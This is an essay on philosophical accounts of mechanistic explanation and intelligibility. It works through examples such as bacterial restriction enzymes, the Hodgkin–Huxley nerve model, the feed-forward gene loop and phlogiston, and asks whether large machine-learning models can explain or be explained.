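# Mechanistic explanation, its tests of intelligibility, and large machine-learning models

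## What a mechanistic explanation is and what a learned model is

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts fit together to produce the result. Biologists routinely rely on these explanations, and since the 1990s philosophers of science have tried to state exactly what one must contain. Machine learning is relevant because models that a computer has fitted to data now predict many things that biologists would like to explain. The larger models are also complicated enough that researchers study their insides much as a physiologist studies an organ.

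Bacterial restriction is a convenient first example of a mechanism. Viruses called phages infect bacteria by getting their DNA inside the cell. Many bacteria resist with a pair of enzymes. A restriction enzyme cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, which leaves the phage's DNA in pieces. The bacterium's own DNA contains the same sequence, but a modification enzyme protects it by attaching small chemical tags (methyl groups) to those sites, and the restriction enzyme does not cut tagged sites. Kang, Gao and Zhu (2025), in *Bacterial restriction-modification systems*, report that over 90% of bacterial genomes contain such systems. In the most common type, both enzymes act on the same sequence of four to eight DNA letters, such as GGATCC. Other types work differently, and one cuts only DNA that carries a modification.

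The phenomenon, or the thing to be explained, is the bacterium's resistance to infection. The entities are the two enzymes and the two lots of DNA. The activities are what the entities do, here cutting and tagging. The organisation is where the entities are, how much of each there is, and in what order and how fast they act.

Organisation is easy to overlook because a list of parts already looks like an explanation. Kirillov, Morozova and colleagues (2022), in *Cells with stochastically increased methyltransferase to restriction endonuclease ratio provide an entry*, put a restriction system into the bacterium *E. coli*, with a fluorescent label on each enzyme. They then made the cells overproduce one enzyme or the other, which changed the proportions of the parts but not the list. Extra cutting enzyme strengthened the cells' protection against phages, while extra modification enzyme weakened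 it, presumably by tagging the incoming phage DNA before the cutting enzyme reached it. The same imbalance arises by chance, and the cells that phages infected successfully had a higher ratio of modification enzyme to cutting enzyme than the cells that resisted infection.

Timing is also part of organisation. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018) also use restriction as an example in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, but they mistakenly describe the cell as starting to make the enzymes when a phage invades. Uninfected cells already contain both enzymes and also need them in balance, since an excess of the cutting enzyme can kill a cell even without an infection.

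The best-known definition of a mechanism comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and a finishing condition. For restriction, the set-up condition is phage DNA entering a cell where both enzymes are at work, and the finishing condition is that DNA cut into pieces. "Regular" means always or for the most part, which allows for the roughly one-in-a-thousand failure rate that Kirillov and colleagues mention. Machamer and colleagues also want continuity. In a mechanism written A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever that activity cannot be named, as in "The phage enters, and then the infection fails."

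Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations (meaning activities) and their organisation. They are wary of the start-to-finish wording because it suggests a linear sequence, whereas many biological mechanisms respond continuously to a larger system around them, as the heart does to the circulation. Later writers have mostly adopted a less demanding definition. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) includes any organised set of interacting parts that is responsible for the phenomenon. The mechanism need not run regularly or serve any function, so this definition is the easiest to apply outside biology.

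Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that people explain with a model of a mechanism, not with the mechanism itself. Restriction went on in bacteria long before anybody understood it. The model may be a diagram, a description, a set of equations or a simulation, and it can be wrong.

### Models that describe and models that explain

A model can fall short as an explanation by leaving things out or by getting them wrong. Craver names the stages in each case in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006).

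The least explanatory models only reproduce a system's behaviour. Given the same inputs as the system, they return roughly the same outputs, but their parts need not correspond to anything inside it. Craver calls these phenomenal models, and Ptolemy's astronomy is the standard example. Ptolemy had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. The scheme predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles explain why the planets move.

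A critic could insist that Ptolemy's model does explain. Craver admits that more historical examples would not refute this. He argues instead that an explanatory model is more useful, because it lets people work out what would happen if things were different, including when a familiar pattern would break down. He borrows an experiment from the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, whose chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli added a trap in the floor of the tube, and three of seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, they kept doing it. Craver uses this to illustrate knowing a regularity without knowing the mechanism. The evidence is weaker than he makes it sound, because with the trap on top either end works and the old habit does no harm, but his general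 point about control does not depend on the experiment.

A mechanism sketch improves on a phenomenal model by naming some of the parts and activities, but it has gaps. An open gap, such as a box with a question mark, does little harm. Craver worries more about verbs like "encode", "process" and "inhibit", which can make an unidentified activity sound as if it had been identified. An ideally complete description is at the opposite extreme from a sketch, and he grants that it would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone.

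Filling in a model's gaps is not enough either, because a detailed model can be entirely false. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that do produce the phenomenon, and it can be true even if it leaves most of them out.

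### The Hodgkin–Huxley model

Craver's main case is a set of equations for the nerve impulse. A nerve cell at rest keeps a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. During an impulse, or action potential, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, as sodium ions flow in and potassium ions flow out. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, worked from recordings of these currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which they had made with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage. In Craver's notation, they wrote the total current as

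$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V-V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V-V_{Na}) + G_l (V-V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. *V* is the voltage relative to its resting value, each *G* is a maximum conductance (how easily those ions could pass with the path fully open), and *V* with a subscript is the voltage at which that ion's net flow stops. The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time, and determine how open each path is at any moment.

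The fourth power on *n* came from curve fitting. Potassium conductance rises with a delay and falls without one, and the fourth power of a simple variable has that shape. Hodgkin and Huxley said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think it worth the complication. They also offered a physical picture, which they said was probably not correct, in which potassium can cross the membrane only when four particles are all in the right place, and *n* is the proportion of particles in place.

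Using only constants taken from voltage-clamp records, Hodgkin and Huxley's model accurately predicted the shape, height and speed of the action potential, the refractory period that follows it, and much else. They nonetheless warned against treating this success as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes, since quite different equations might have worked equally well. Craver concludes that the model does not explain the action potential and that Hodgkin and Huxley knew this.

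That overstates their view. In the next paragraph they call the permeability changes "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena that the equations fit. The two passages are consistent because the paper explains the impulse by changes in permeability but does not explain those changes. Craver comes close to this reading when he limits his charge to the equations for *n*, *m* and *h*. Others reject the charge more broadly. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), argues that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell by setting molecular detail aside. Pence, in *Potential Controversies* (2017), argues that the model is causal and that Craver and his allies have misread it.

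Nobody disputes that the molecular part was missing in 1952. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) traces how biologists supplied it. At a biophysics meeting in 1966, a session chair let two speakers use the word "channel" only on condition that it implied no mechanism. Evidence then built up, including poisons that block the sodium current but not the potassium current, and recordings of the current through a single channel. In 1984 biologists cloned the sodium channel, a protein of over 1,800 amino acids. Its charged segments looked like the part that moves when the voltage changes, and later experiments confirmed that they do.

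Some of Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 conjectures proved correct. They argued that some charged component of the membrane must move, producing a current of at most a few per cent of the sodium current. Experimenters recorded that current some twenty years later, at about 2% of the sodium current. The exponent in *n*⁴ also matches the four voltage-sensing parts of a potassium channel. Craver attributes the resemblance between the equations and the channels to luck. That seems right for the exponent but ungenerous for the moving charge, which Hodgkin and Huxley inferred from their data.

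### What a learned model is

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of their equations and worked out the constants themselves. In machine learning, an algorithm sets the constants, often in a formula so flexible that nobody expects its terms to correspond to anything in particular. Ratti and López-Rubio say the process requires a set of input variables, a set of outputs, and a sample of cases in which both are known. The algorithm searches for a quantitative relation between inputs and outputs, producing a model that predicts outputs for new inputs.

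Restriction can serve as an imaginary application. Kirillov and colleagues' fluorescent labels give two measurements for each bacterium, the amount *M* of modification enzyme and the amount *R* of cutting enzyme. Those are the input variables. The output is whether a phage infects that cell successfully. About the simplest model one could train calculates a score

$$s = w_1 \log M + w_2 \log R + b$$

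and predicts a successful infection whenever *s* is above zero. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and *b* are the parameters. Training begins with arbitrary values for them, compares the model's predictions with what happened to the recorded cells, shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The real test comes on cells that played no part in training, because a model with enough parameters can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

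Given what the experiment found, training would probably end with $w_1$ positive and $w_2$ negative. If the two are equal in size, the score becomes $w_1 \log (M/R) + b$, and the prediction depends only on the ratio of the enzymes. A neural network chains many sums like this one. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Large language models contain billions of parameters or more.

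The word "feature" has two meanings here. Statisticians use it for a measured property of each case, such as *M* or *R*, though "input variable" is clearer. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it for a pattern of activity in the network that stands for some property of the input, and "learned feature" is a better name for that. If one unit in a network trained on *M* and *R* came to track their ratio, the ratio would be a learned feature. Nobody supplied it as an input, so a researcher would have to find it by examining the trained network. In a network that classifies photographs, the input variables are the brightness values of the pixels, and the learned features may stand for edges, fur or wheels. An investigator chooses the input variables before training and can count them, but their number doesn't indicate how many features the network will learn.

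Even if the network trained on bacteria predicts infections very well, it does not seem to explain why bacteria resist phages. It contains two amounts and perhaps a ratio, but nothing that represents cutting or tagging, so it is closer to Ptolemy's circles than to the ion channel. Still, a biologist might learn from it that the ratio matters, and a bigger model, trained on thousands of molecular measurements, might have components that match real ones. Ratti and López-Rubio take up the open question of whether a learned model can explain something in the world.

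Whether anyone can explain the learned model itself as a mechanism is a separate question. The phenomenon would then be the network's behaviour, the entities would be its units and learned features, and the activities would be the calculations they carry out. The network would take the bacterium's place as the thing to be modelled. A researcher might trace every step from *M* and *R* to the prediction and still learn nothing about what the enzymes do to DNA. A network might also help biologists find the right molecules even if nobody understood how the network worked.

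## Causal connectivity and how much detail it requires

A bacterium with plenty of modification enzyme but too little cutting enzyme has all the right parts, yet phages can still infect it. Mechanists need an account of organisation to explain what such a cell lacks. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, require that the components of an organised system make different contributions to what the whole does, and that those contributions depend on one another in specific ways. Levy and Bechtel focus mainly on one kind of dependence, causal connectivity, meaning which components cause changes in which others.

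Water in a flask has no organisation in this sense, at least if the phenomenon is its weight, because every spoonful contributes in the same way regardless of the others. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, call such a whole an aggregate. Its properties are sums of its parts' properties, so they stay the same when the parts are rearranged. Povich and Craver treat aggregates as the lower limit of organisation, which implies that organisation comes in degrees.

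Diffusion is a less obvious case. A drop of dye in still water spreads until the colour is even. The dye molecules interact with the water molecules by colliding with them, so a definition that required only interacting parts would count diffusion as a mechanism. But every dye molecule plays the same role, and it makes no difference which of them collides with what. The dye spreads because more molecules wander out of a crowded region than into it.

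Something this simple can still play a causal role in a mechanism. Cells make ATP, a molecule that supplies them with energy, by letting protons flow across a membrane from the side where they are more concentrated. As Levy and Bechtel point out in *Towards Mechanism 2.0* (2016), the working part is the difference in concentration, and no individual proton matters. The membrane separates the two concentrations and an enzyme in it uses the flow, so the whole mechanism is organised even though the protons are not.

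The ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell, easily meets both conditions. One of its two subunits matches carrier molecules against an RNA message, and the other joins the amino acids they bring into a chain. If a carrier arrives with the wrong amino acid, the protein contains a mistake even though everything else works normally.

A bare list of genes leaves out how the cell is organised. Suppose a study finds 200 genes that are more active in tumours than in healthy tissue. These genes probably do different things within an organised cell, but the list does not show which gene switches on which, or whether a given gene contributes to the tumour or merely responds to it.

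### How experiments establish connections

Biologists usually find out whether one component affects another by changing the first and watching the second. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this practice, and Craver and several other mechanists have adopted his theory. Under this theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) quotes Woodward's description of causal relations as "potentially exploitable for the purposes of manipulation and control".

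A change to X counts as an intervention only if the experimenter sets X regardless of whatever normally sets it, using a method that does not affect Y except through X. Kirillov and colleagues' work on restriction contains both a correlation and an intervention. Infection correlated with a high ratio of modification enzyme to cutting enzyme, but something else, such as a cell's stage of growth, could have both raised the ratio and helped the phage.

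Forcing cells to overproduce each enzyme rules out most explanations of that sort. Making the extra protein uses a cell's resources and so may have side effects, but a general drain on resources would be unlikely to shift resistance in opposite directions, as the two enzymes did.

Even a perfect correlation can mislead. Franklin-Hall imagines a rival to the textbook account of how a neuron passes on a signal. In the textbook account, a chemical messenger (a neurotransmitter) binds to one end of the cell and opens channels there. A voltage change travels along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and the cell releases neurotransmitter. Suppose the binding also makes the membrane vibrate slightly every time, with no further effect. A model that ran from binding to vibration to calcium to release would then predict every release correctly. But if an experimenter held the membrane still,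 the neuron would release its neurotransmitter anyway, so the vibration doesn't belong in the model.

Machamer and the philosopher James Bogen are mechanists who explain causation in terms of activities, such as cutting and binding, rather than interventions. They think nothing general distinguishes activities that produce an effect from occurrences that do not, so they leave scientists to identify the productive ones case by case. Franklin-Hall objects that, on this view, the only reason to reject the vibration model is that competent scientists would reject it. Woodward's theory at least lets us identify an experiment that would settle the matter.

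Craver also proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether something is a component of a given mechanism. A part is a component if changing the part can change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does can change the part. A poison that blocks sodium channels stops the nerve impulse, and making the nerve fire opens the channels, so the channels are components of the mechanism. The heart fails the test for word recognition, because stopping a person's heart would stop them recognising words, but recognising a word leaves the heart beating much as before. The pupils fail it for mental arithmetic, because difficult sums make them widen, but people whose pupils are fixed by eye drops can still do the sums.

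The requirement to change "what the whole does" is awkward, because nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do. Franklin-Hall reports a workable reading from Craver, in which the experimenter supplies the input that normally starts the mechanism and then looks at the part. The relation between part and whole is also not causal in the ordinary way. Povich and Craver compare it to saying a sentence, which does not cause the saying of its first half. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) describes the test as extending Woodward's ideas to experiments that connect two levels, a whole and its parts.

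Povich and Craver admit that the test misses some components. The walls around an engine's pistons, for example, do not change as the engine runs. A redundant part can also fail without affecting the whole, because another part does the same job. They conclude that passing the test is enough to count something as a component, but failing it does not rule it out. Redundancy is a particular problem for experimenters who disable one part at a time, since they may dismiss two parts even though the system would fail if both were disabled.

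### From real connections to a model of them

These tests concern connections in the world. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model must map onto those connections to explain anything. Under their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M), the model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in it.

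One of their cases is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, slip abruptly into mirror-image movement if they keep speeding up. In its simplest form, the model describes this with a single variable, φ, which measures how far one finger's cycle is from the other's. φ is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement.

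$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -A\sin\varphi - 2B\sin 2\varphi$$

Parallel movement is stable in this equation only while *B/A* is greater than 1/4. The model assumes that the ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below 1/4, only the mirror-image movement remains stable. φ is a relation between two moving fingers, and neither *A* nor *B* stands for a muscle or a nerve cell. By the mapping requirement, the model therefore describes the switch without explaining it.

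Suppose a biologist has established by intervention that X affects Y and that X and Y both affect Z, and draws a graph with an arrow for each influence. Each arrow represents a real causal relation, which a table of correlations can't establish. But the graph doesn't show what activity each arrow stands for, how fast it works, or how X and Y combine to affect Z. These details are needed to answer some questions but not others.

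### The feed-forward loop

Biologists call this pattern of three arrows a feed-forward loop. It is a network motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs in the networks through which genes switch one another on and off. Levy and Bechtel use research on network motifs to illustrate their case for abstraction.

Let X, Y and Z be proteins. A signal activates X, and active X makes the cell produce Y. The cell produces Z only when X is active *and* the amount of Y has reached a threshold *K*.

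Suppose the signal arrives at time zero, when the cell contains no Y. From then on the cell makes Y at a constant rate β and removes it at a rate proportional to the amount present:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \beta - aY$$

Here *a* is the removal rate. The amount of Y climbs towards a steady level, $Y^* = \beta/a$, at which removal balances production. Solving the equation gives

$$Y(t) = Y^*\left(1 - e^{-at}\right)$$

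Z production begins at the time *T* when Y reaches the threshold. Setting *Y(T)* equal to *K* and rearranging gives the delay:

$$T = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(\frac{1}{1 - K/Y^*}\right)$$

If the threshold *K* is half of the steady level *Y\**, the delay is (ln 2)/*a*, which is Y's half-life. If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, the cell starts making Z 30 minutes after the signal. A threshold at nine-tenths of the steady level would lengthen the delay to about 100 minutes. If the threshold were above the steady level, the cell would never make Z.

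The loop is slow to start making Z, but it stops as soon as the signal does, because Z production needs X as well as Y. A signal that lasts only 20 minutes produces no Z, which could be useful to a cell whose surroundings fluctuate.

Now suppose that either X or Y is enough to make the cell produce Z. The graph has the same three arrows, and each still stands for activation, but Z production now begins at once. After a long signal ends, production continues until Y has decayed to the threshold, which takes (1/*a*) ln(*Y\**/*K*), or 30 minutes with the same numbers. Someone with only the graph could not tell whether Z production would be slow to start or slow to stop.

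With the "and" rule, however, the delay does not depend on what the parts are made of. The formula contains only a removal rate and the ratio of a threshold to a steady level. An electrical circuit can behave the same way if a switch connects a battery to a capacitor through a resistor, and a lamp lights only when the switch is on and the capacitor has reached half its final voltage. The voltage obeys the same equation as Y, with 1/(resistance × capacitance) in place of *a*. An ideal capacitor of 1,000 microfarads and a resistor of 2.6 megohms would delay the lamp by 30 minutes. The formula assumes that production is constant, removal is proportional, the threshold is sharp, and X responds much faster than Y. Any system that meets those assumptions will have the delay it gives.

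This does not show that any particular cell works this way. The loop remains a how-possibly model until somebody finds the three proteins and establishes the connections between them. Interventions would help here too. If an experimenter kept Y permanently above the threshold, the delay should vanish. If the experimenter instead halved Y's removal rate without changing its production, Y would climb towards a steady level twice as high and, less obviously, the delay should fall from 30 minutes to about 25.

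### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Levy and Bechtel argue that scientists can explain how a pattern of connections behaves by setting aside the specifics of the parts and using general tools such as graph theory. The loop supports their argument because adding Y's amino acid sequence to the derivation would not make the delay clearer and would obscure what the cell has in common with the capacitor.

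This seems to conflict with Craver's earlier picture, in which models lie on a scale from a mechanism sketch to an ideally complete description. If completeness is the ideal, every extra detail would seem to improve an explanation. Craver denies that he is committed to this. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points to his own admission that an ideally complete description would be unwieldy, and adds that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out.

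That reply concedes a lot to the critics. If modellers leave out details only because people cannot cope with them, a reader with unlimited patience would still be better off with all of them. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, give the stronger answer that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction. The phenomena that scientists want to explain are usually general. If the phenomenon is a delay that occurs in many kinds of cell, what produces it must be something those cells share, namely certain components, some of their causal powers and some of the relations between them. Protein Y has a mass, but its mass plays no part in the delay except perhaps through the quantities already in the formula. On this view, even a reader with unlimited patience loses nothing when a modeller leaves the mass out.

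Craver and Kaplan have since taken a similar position. They reject the idea that more detail is always better and ask for more *relevant* detail, where relevance depends on the exact contrast being explained. Explaining why the cell starts making Z after 30 minutes and not immediately requires the loop, the removal rate and the threshold. Explaining why it takes 30 minutes in one strain and 20 in a mutant may well require Y's amino acid sequence, if the mutation changes how quickly the cell breaks Y down. So the same fact can be irrelevant to one explanation and central to another. On this point, Craver has little left to disagree about with Levy and Bechtel.

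The appeal to relevance doesn't limit how much detail to include, though. If Y's removal rate matters, then presumably so do the enzyme that removes Y, the enzyme's shape, and the atoms that give it that shape. Each affects the delay by affecting the one before it.

Franklin-Hall thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that mechanists have no rule for choosing the parts. Someone could divide a neuron crosswise into four large chunks and model it as a chain in which neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter. Everything in this model is true and its connections are causal, yet it seems to explain hardly anything.

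The quarters also pass the tests Craver proposes for real components. Several kinds of instrument can detect their properties. An experimenter can manipulate one quarter to affect the next. The quarters exist in healthy cells, and they keep the properties that matter as long as the neuron keeps working. They even pass the test of mutual manipulability, since damaging a quarter can change what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what the quarter does.

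Mechanists might answer that the right parts are the ones that working scientists recognise. Franklin-Hall considers this a retreat, because it reports what scientists do without explaining why. Saying that an explanation should go down exactly one level, to the immediate components, doesn't help either, because it presupposes a way to tell components from mere pieces. Mechanists also need a reason to stop at one level, since they already think that opening the black box improves an explanation.

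The most promising reply draws on Woodward's approach, on which the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) notes that people prefer explanations that are fairly abstract but not extremely so, and argues that such explanations serve this purpose best. Applied to the neuron, his argument favors the textbook model, as one would hope. An experimenter using the model with four quarters would know to intervene on the second quarter, but not how. One using the textbook model would know to try blocking the sodium channels or keeping the calcium out. A model of every atom would specify one exact arrangement, but almost any small change to that arrangement would leave the outcome the same.

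To decide when to stop adding detail, Woodward also suggests holding the quantities already in the model fixed and asking whether finer details still make a difference. Two versions of protein Y might have different sequences but the same removal rate and the same ratio of threshold to steady level. They would then produce the same delay, so a model of the delay that includes those two numbers doesn't need the sequence. For the same reason, it doesn't need to include the enzyme that removes Y.

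This is not quite the rule Franklin-Hall asks for. The check works only after somebody has found the right quantities, and Blanchard's standard is a way to compare explanations, not to find a good one. Still, Franklin-Hall's examples seem to show that mechanists lack a general rule, not that they have no grounds for preferring ion channels to quarter-neurons.

### Very large systems

The loop suggests that a mechanistic explanation can leave out details. If it had to include every one, nobody could give a mechanistic explanation of anything as complicated as a cell. Size alone therefore does not put a system beyond mechanistic explanation, even a learned model with billions of parameters, although Ratti and López-Rubio argue that such models explain less as they grow. The mapping requirement is that the model's variables and dependencies match, at some level of description, the components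 and causal relations of the target. A model that leaves out molecular detail can still meet this requirement, but one with the wrong connections fails it even if it predicts well, as the vibrating membrane illustrates.

Whether abstraction is possible depends on the system, however. The derivation can ignore Y's chemistry because two numbers capture its whole effect on the delay. A large system might not have a small set of numbers that does this.

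Povich and Craver give a reason to expect modules in living things, taken from Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds each watch from stable sub-assemblies and loses only a little work when interrupted. The other has to hold every piece in place until the watch is finished, and so loses all the work on it. By similar reasoning, evolved systems should tend to consist of modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them. A biologist can then treat a whole module as one component and ignore its insides for a while. But Povich and Craver also allow for mechanisms with no such intermediate structure, such as a regular network of simple nodes. Researchers have to investigate a given system to find out which sort it is.

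The number of possible connections grows quickly too. A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows from one component to another, which is 6 for the three proteins in the loop and more than 18 million for a bacterium with 4,300 genes. Disabling each gene in turn and measuring all the others would take only 4,300 experiments, but the results would mix direct effects with indirect ones. In the feed-forward loop, disabling either X or Y stops Z production, so these results don't show whether X acts on Z directly or only through Y. To find out, an experimenter has to keep Y high while disabling X.

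Researchers can detect redundant parts only by disabling them together, and a genome with 4,300 genes has over nine million pairs to test. Those who study artificial neural networks have a great advantage over biologists because they can alter any unit they like, but they have many more pairs to test.

Some systems change their connections as they run. Levy and Bechtel describe the daily clock of cyanobacteria, whose core consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. For part of the cycle, KaiA binds to KaiC and helps it gain phosphate groups. Later, KaiB binds to KaiC, KaiA moves over to KaiB, and KaiC loses its phosphate groups. The proportions of KaiC in its various states indicate the time of day. Biologists often draw separate diagrams for the different stages because the proteins' binding partners change.

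Three proteins are still few enough to follow in one's head, but Levy and Bechtel say that when a mechanism has several feedback loops, scientists can no longer work out its behaviour this way and have to use equations and computer simulations. Even when a simulation represents every component and connection correctly, its user may have to run it again to find out what would happen if one of them changed.

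## Intelligibility as the ability to use a model

Some philosophers would say that an accurate simulation explains a mechanism even if its user can't predict the effects of a change. Others think a model explains something only if somebody can use it, and they call this property intelligibility.

Philosophers of science used to avoid the subject of understanding. The logical empiricists, who shaped the field in the mid-twentieth century, wanted a logical analysis of explanation. According to the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt, they considered understanding subjective and left it to historians and psychologists. De Regt has done as much as anyone to revive interest in it, mainly by treating understanding as a skill. People can say that a theory explains a phenomenon without mentioning anyone who uses the theory, but de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out that understanding always involves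 someone who understands.

### De Regt's account

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed a general criterion for the intelligibility of theories and argued that whether a theory meets it depends on context and can change over time. De Regt developed the idea in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), which defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities of a theory" that make the theory easier to use. Using a theory mainly means building models of particular phenomena, which takes judgement as well as knowledge of the equations.

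De Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as a value that people attach to its qualities, because different qualities help different groups of scientists. *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler's review of the book, lists the main ones as visualisability, an appeal to causes, and unification (bringing many phenomena under a few principles). None of them is indispensable. In an earlier paper on the change from classical to quantum physics, *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, de Regt concluded that picturing processes in space and time can help physicists but isn't necessary. De Regt (2018), in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, says more simply that theories are intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully.

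The book also proposes a test of intelligibility: a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without doing exact calculations. Take the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules. If someone heats a sealed container of gas, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Scientists can see that it will rise without using an equation to calculate the new pressure.

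Someone who knows how the feed-forward loop works can similarly predict, without the formula, that halving protein Y's removal rate will shorten the delay. The cell makes Y as fast as before but loses it more slowly, so Y reaches the threshold sooner. Calculating how much shorter the delay will be requires the formula.

Lawler points out that de Regt has given only a sufficient condition for a theory to be intelligible to scientists, which is that they can foresee its consequences. Scientists who can't foresee them might still be able to use the theory in some other way, so the criterion can't show that any theory is unintelligible. Lawler also suspects that foreseeing the consequences is a sign of intelligibility rather than what makes a theory intelligible.

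Finally, de Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. The explanation does not have to be true. Khalifa (2017), reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, worries that a just-so story could meet these conditions. Khalifa also notes that de Regt is willing to say that, in some contexts, the length of a flagpole's shadow explains the pole's height. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the height from the shadow, but the pole stays the same height as the sun climbs and the shadow shortens.

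### From theories to mechanistic models

Molecular biologists mostly reason from models of particular mechanisms and seldom derive those models from a general theory. Ratti and López-Rubio therefore apply de Regt's idea directly to the models. De Regt had already extended his account to models in *Scientific understanding* (2015), where he identified understanding with the ability to use them to predict and control a system.

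Ratti and López-Rubio consider a mechanistic model intelligible if its user can treat it as a schema, an outline with blanks to fill in. Their example is transcription, the process by which a cell copies a gene into RNA. In the general model, an unspecified protein called a transcription factor acts on an unspecified gene. A biologist can fill in both for a particular tissue to get a specific hypothesis to test.

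A model also counts as intelligible if its user can base build-it tests on it, that is, treat it as instructions for producing or altering the phenomenon and check the result. To do this, the user must anticipate how changing one step would affect the others. This requirement, the usability test, is stricter than de Regt's criterion in two ways. First, it concerns changes to the parts of a mechanism, so being able to calculate a pole's height from its shadow would not be enough. Second, Ratti and López-Rubio treat it as necessary: they hold that a model nobody can use in this way cannot become an explanation. De Regt gives only a sufficient condition, which does not support that claim, so the claim needs a separate argument.

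The model of restriction easily passes this test. Ratti and López-Rubio give the example of stopping a cell from making the modification enzyme. As the cell goes on copying its DNA, some of the new copies carry no tags, so the cutting enzyme, which is still present, cuts them. If an experimenter removes the cutting enzyme instead, phages get in but the cell's own DNA is unharmed.

A person can also use the model to work out a less obvious consequence without calculating anything. Suppose one phage survives and multiplies. The infected cell's modification enzyme tags the new phages' DNA just as it tags the cell's own, so the offspring can infect neighbouring cells of the same strain with little resistance.

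The same person could not say how much extra modification enzyme a cell can contain before most infections succeed, because that depends on amounts and speeds, which the simple model leaves out. So the model is usable for only some questions, which fits Ratti and López-Rubio's view that intelligibility comes in degrees. They expect intelligibility to fall as a model gains detail, because the user has more steps to keep in mind. Lawler complains that de Regt also allows for degrees of understanding but has no way to accommodate them. The usability test suggests a rough measure, which is how many of the possible changes a user can follow through correctly.

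### Usable but false

Ratti and López-Rubio's mistaken version of restriction, in which the cell starts making both enzymes when a phage invades, shows that a usable model can be wrong. This version is no harder to reason with than the correct one, but it wrongly implies that blocking the modification enzyme would not hurt an uninfected cell. The two versions are about equally intelligible, and choosing between them takes an experiment.

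López-Rubio and Ratti's related paper, *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it is about, and is concerned with the former. A person can understand a model without understanding the phenomenon, as in their example of phlogiston.

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. Heating a metal's calx (now called its oxide) with charcoal produces the metal, because charcoal is rich in phlogiston and gives it to the calx. Chemists could also use the theory to predict new results. Joseph Priestley came to identify phlogiston with "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. When he heated lead calx in this gas, the gas disappeared and metallic lead formed, as the theory predicts.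 In fact, the hydrogen had removed oxygen from the calx.

*The Hidden History of Phlogiston* discusses how good phlogiston theory was by the standards of its time. It cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks new evidence defeated the theory in the 1780s but grants that it initially fitted the facts about as well as Lavoisier's rival theory. *Making the unreal real* argues that phlogiston passes some philosophers' tests for real entities, including the test of whether experimenters can manipulate it. If that is correct, a model's success in the laboratory does not guarantee that its components exist.

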